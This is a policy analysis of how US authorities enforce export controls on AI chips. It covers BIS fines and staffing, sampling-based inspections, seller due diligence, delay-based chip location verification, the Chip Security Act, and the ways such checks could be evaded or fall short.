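The claim cannot easily refer to total penalties. In April 2023, under President Biden, BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine would be $5.4 billion, while Applied Materials' settlement and a $95 million settlement with the software company Cadence in July 2025 total about $347 million. Annual averages do not help much either, because Seagate's fine alone averages $75 million a year over Biden's term, and 18 times that is $1.35 billion a year.

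The departments may have reached the figure of 18 by comparing a year of high penalties with a year of very low ones, by comparing the typical fine in each period, or by including money from criminal cases. Until Commerce publishes the totals, the figure is weak evidence.

Even a real increase of that size would be weak evidence about AI chips. The Applied Materials and Cadence cases concerned factory equipment and chip design software, and both involved conduct from years earlier. A single large settlement can also change the total for a whole year. Fines are a reasonable measure of how hard BIS is pressing big American companies, which can afford to pay them.

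### What BIS has the staff to check

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, which is 18% of the value of the servers in the New York smuggling case. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even that amount would be enough, partly because the bureau's technology is so outdated.

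BIS was small when the chip controls began. In the later Biden years, it had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Its roughly 1,500 end-use checks a year were spread across every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. The larger budget has probably paid for some growth since then.

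Nvidia shipped 3.6 million Blackwell processors in less than a year. If BIS had used all 1,500 checks on them, it would have made one visit for every 2,400 processors. This ratio overstates the difficulty, because many of those processors stayed in the United States and one visit can cover a whole data center. A single visit would have covered the 2,304 chips in Jakarta. But inspectors can confirm only where the chips are that day, and the owner could ship them out the following week.

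Inspectors do not need to examine every chip. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If an operator had sold 10% of its chips, an inspector who checked 29 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one chip was missing, whether the data center was supposed to hold 2,000 chips or 20,000. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300.

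The calculation assumes the inspector has an accurate list of the chips that should be there, which BIS often lacks. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show how many chips exporters have shipped to a buyer over time, but not what the buyer has now. BIS does not generally require buyers to keep inventory logs.

### Inspections that are harder to fake

In the New York case, the defendants allegedly put serial number labels on the replica servers they showed inspectors, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who accompanies them, look for signs of label tampering and make sure the equipment works. A replica with a copied label would still fail a check that requires a cryptographic response from a working chip.

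Their report also describes cheaper alternatives, such as video inspections, in which an auditor watches through fixed cameras or tells an employee where to carry one. The auditor can ask for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code, to make it harder to pass off a recording as live video. Real-time video fakes are a growing problem for this method, so it works better as a follow-up than as the only check.

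BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in Shenzhen would struggle to meet the deadline. Occasional requests would add little work for owners, because data centers already remove chips that fail. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, about 0.45% a year needed replacing. Embassies, however, would need secure storage and staff who could recognize fake chips.

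None of these checks covers chips in transit. To track those, American authorities have secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse or a buyer, but officials first have to choose the right shipment, and smugglers can look for the tracker when they repack the servers.

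### What sellers must do

Because BIS can inspect so few buyers, the rules leave much of the checking to sellers. A seller that notices a warning sign must investigate it before shipping. If it cannot find a satisfactory explanation, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence, according to the BIS rule for chip factories (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The seller cannot protect itself by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

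Typical warning signs include an order much larger than the buyer's business needs and equipment that does not suit its stated destination. In May 2025, BIS added warning signs for data centers, such as a buyer that cannot show it has the electricity and cooling to run the chips. Company-1 in the New York case, which was short of data center space, probably could not have shown this.

Sellers also have to find out who owns their customers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use software that searches company filings for links to restricted parties. Such software could find the kind of ownership records reporters found for New Matrix. These checks work best before a sale, because they do not show what happens to the chips afterward.

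A seller's responsibility also weakens as chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly to users, but many go through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia is generally not liable for what a reseller does unless it knew the reseller would divert the chips. The reseller is liable, but BIS may have no practical way to collect a fine from a reseller abroad.

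Customers can also lie to chip factories about what their designs will do. BIS first told factories to treat a chip as probably controlled if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. A designer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors from one company and have another package it into something more powerful.

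Under the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, the simplest way for a factory to overcome the presumption that a chip needs a licence is to work with a designer that BIS has approved. BIS also accepts "authorized" designers, which must be headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and give the factory information to pass on to BIS. Since April 13, 2026, a designer must have applied for full approval to count as authorized, and the status ends 180 days after it applies. BIS therefore has to examine new designers rather than rely indefinitely on where they are based.

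### Approved data centers

BIS can also review a data center operator once, in advance, and then let it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. It created the Data Center Validated End User program for this in 2024. Approved operators had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, which gave inspectors records they lack elsewhere.

The AI Diffusion Rule expanded the program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists requirements for cybersecurity, staff vetting, supply chains and ownership. The owner of the chips was supposed to apply, and had to identify any other companies that owned the building, guarded it or had access to the system. Companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or a D:5 country could not take part in either version of the program.

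Those versions were tied to quotas that BIS rescinded in November 2026. The basic idea would still be useful in Malaysia or Singapore, where a well-run local operator now needs a licence for a routine purchase. The operator would give BIS regular inventories in return for faster approval. The main risk is that an operator behaves well until it has enough chips to make diversion worthwhile, so BIS would need to keep inspecting it.

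### How chip location checks work

Most of these checks happen before a sale or during an occasional visit. Location verification would let officials check much more often, using the chips themselves. GPS does not work for this because its signals are too weak to reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. The leading proposal instead measures how quickly a chip answers a message:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key in each chip, and a registry records where the chip is supposed to be.
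2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new number each time prevents someone from replaying an old answer.
4. The server measures the total delay and works out the farthest the chip could be.
5. If the answer is too slow or never arrives, an investigator follows up.

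The calculation relies on the speed of light. A signal in fiber-optic cable travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go both ways:

Maximum distance = delay × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is registered at a data center in Johor, just across the water from a landmark server in Singapore. If the server receives the chip's reply 3 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from the server, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

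The Johor chip is much closer than 300 kilometers. Its answer takes 3 milliseconds because cables do not run in straight lines and the chip needs time to sign the number. Regulators would have to allow enough delay for chips in permitted locations to pass, although allowing more delay enlarges the area where a chip could be. A limit of 10 milliseconds would allow distances of up to 1,000 kilometers, which still excludes mainland China. A smuggler with a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, could extend that to 1,500 kilometers but could not pass the test from Shenzhen.

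Using several servers can narrow the location further. The delay to each server limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests comparing each delay with past measurements from the same area, since real networks are slower than the physical limit.

The method is least useful near borders. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so a server there could rule out China only if a chip's response arrived in less than 1.4 milliseconds. Even a chip that is where its owner claims might respond more slowly than that. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which an ordinary connection takes six times as long as the theoretical minimum. In that case, a chip would have to be within 100 kilometers of the server to respond within 6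 milliseconds. Regulators would therefore need many servers close to data centers, especially in countries next to an embargoed one.

### Tests and Nvidia's own software

Researchers have already demonstrated a basic chip location check with H100s. The demonstration used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a full system might not need many purpose-built servers. But the chips' owners cooperated, so the demonstration does not show how well the method would work against smugglers.

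Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It lets data center operators monitor the condition of their chips and can estimate the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The tool was optional at first, so smugglers would not have used it.

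On December 1, 2026, two days before Jensen Huang testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the tool would verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

This requirement would cover companies like Megaspeed, and could quickly show whether many of their chips had stopped reporting. But it is a supplier's policy, like the no-sell list, and Nvidia could change it. Nvidia also has an interest in not finding that a large customer broke the rules. The requirement does not obviously apply to a telecoms company such as Indosat or to a trader who buys used servers.

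### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company policy into a government requirement. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group in the House introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

The original bill gave chipmakers 180 days to comply. The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism has to help show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as current techniques allow.

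The committee's text of the bill does not require electronic tracking. Commerce could instead choose on-site audits or certifications by the company that holds the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text refers to "periodic" audits when it should require random ones. With enough warning of an audit, an operator could bring in borrowed servers or build replicas. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice audits in its regulations.

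A June 2026 draft amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. That would give officials time to test the technology, but it would delay any effect the controls have on smuggling.

As of December 9, 2026, the bill was part of the House's final version of the annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. The package was not yet law, but Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had allowed the bills to advance by approving them the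 week before, as Huang faced questions about Megaspeed.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later supports Foster's account, at least on whether the basic technology works.

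### Tampering and silent chips

A smuggler cannot make a distant chip's signal travel faster than light, but might be able to have a machine closer to the landmark server reply in its place. If someone with physical access extracted a chip's secret key, a small computer in Johor could use the key to sign messages while the chip ran in Shenzhen. The server would receive a fast, correctly signed reply, and the chip would pass the location check.

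Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences between them, which are harder to copy than a key. Their method recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would have to work just as well on hundreds of thousands of chips that age, heat up and receive software updates. Even an imperfect system would make smuggling harder, because extracting keys from thousands of chips would be much more work than relabeling boxes.

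Attackers could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. Using several independent servers makes this harder.

The simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. A chip that stops responding might be in Shenzhen, but it might also be broken, in storage or on a ship. At the failure rate in the supercomputing study, ordinary failures in a fleet of 100,000 chips would lead to about 450 replacements a year. Investigators would learn more if 2,000 chips at one site stopped responding in the same week. The check also reveals nothing until someone installs the chips and connects them to a network, so if smugglers diverted servers on the way to their first buyer, the chips would never have responded at all.

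*Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that delay-based checks would produce useful leads if inspectors could investigate them, but that supporters have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. CSET recommends that one organization remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. It also recommends that an independent company certified by BIS run the servers, so that Nvidia isn't left to report on its own customers.

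### Security, privacy and cost

Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain "backdoors," or hidden ways to gain access, and Nvidia has argued against both backdoors and "kill switches," which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Delay-based checks need neither, because the chip only has to sign a number and the landmark server does not receive the customer's data or models. Any new software could still have flaws that hackers exploit, so outside experts would need to examine it.

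Location checks also intrude fairly little on privacy. A delay of 3 milliseconds places a chip within 300 kilometers, which is much less precise than the address on the delivery note. A registry of every AI chip and its owner would be more sensitive, because competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would like to see it. BIS would have to protect it at least as well as the licence applications it already holds.

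The direct costs are low. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $25,000 each to run per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is about $3.50 for each of Nvidia's 3.6 million Blackwells. The estimate does not cover the inspectors who would follow up on suspicious results. CSET calls the cost of a full system feasible but "non-trivial."

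Nvidia could lose sales if customers distrust chips that report their location to Washington. Some could buy from Huawei instead, once it has enough chips to sell. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that location checks would help American exports because BIS could approve more sales if it could detect diversion afterward. That depends on BIS relaxing other restrictions in return. If it keeps its licence requirement for Malaysia and adds tracking, Malaysian buyers will only see another burden.

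### What a location cannot show

A chip's location does not identify its user. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out. All 2,304 chips in Jakarta would have passed a location check while INF Tech used them from Shanghai.

Location checks can therefore help with smuggling but not with the November rule on renting, which depends on who the customers are. To enforce that rule, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing a cloud company provides to each customer. An auditor could compare contracts with the provider's records of which machines each customer used, and add up the total for companies from D:5 countries. This would test the 12 million TPP threshold directly, and would require data center operators to open their customer records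 to auditors.
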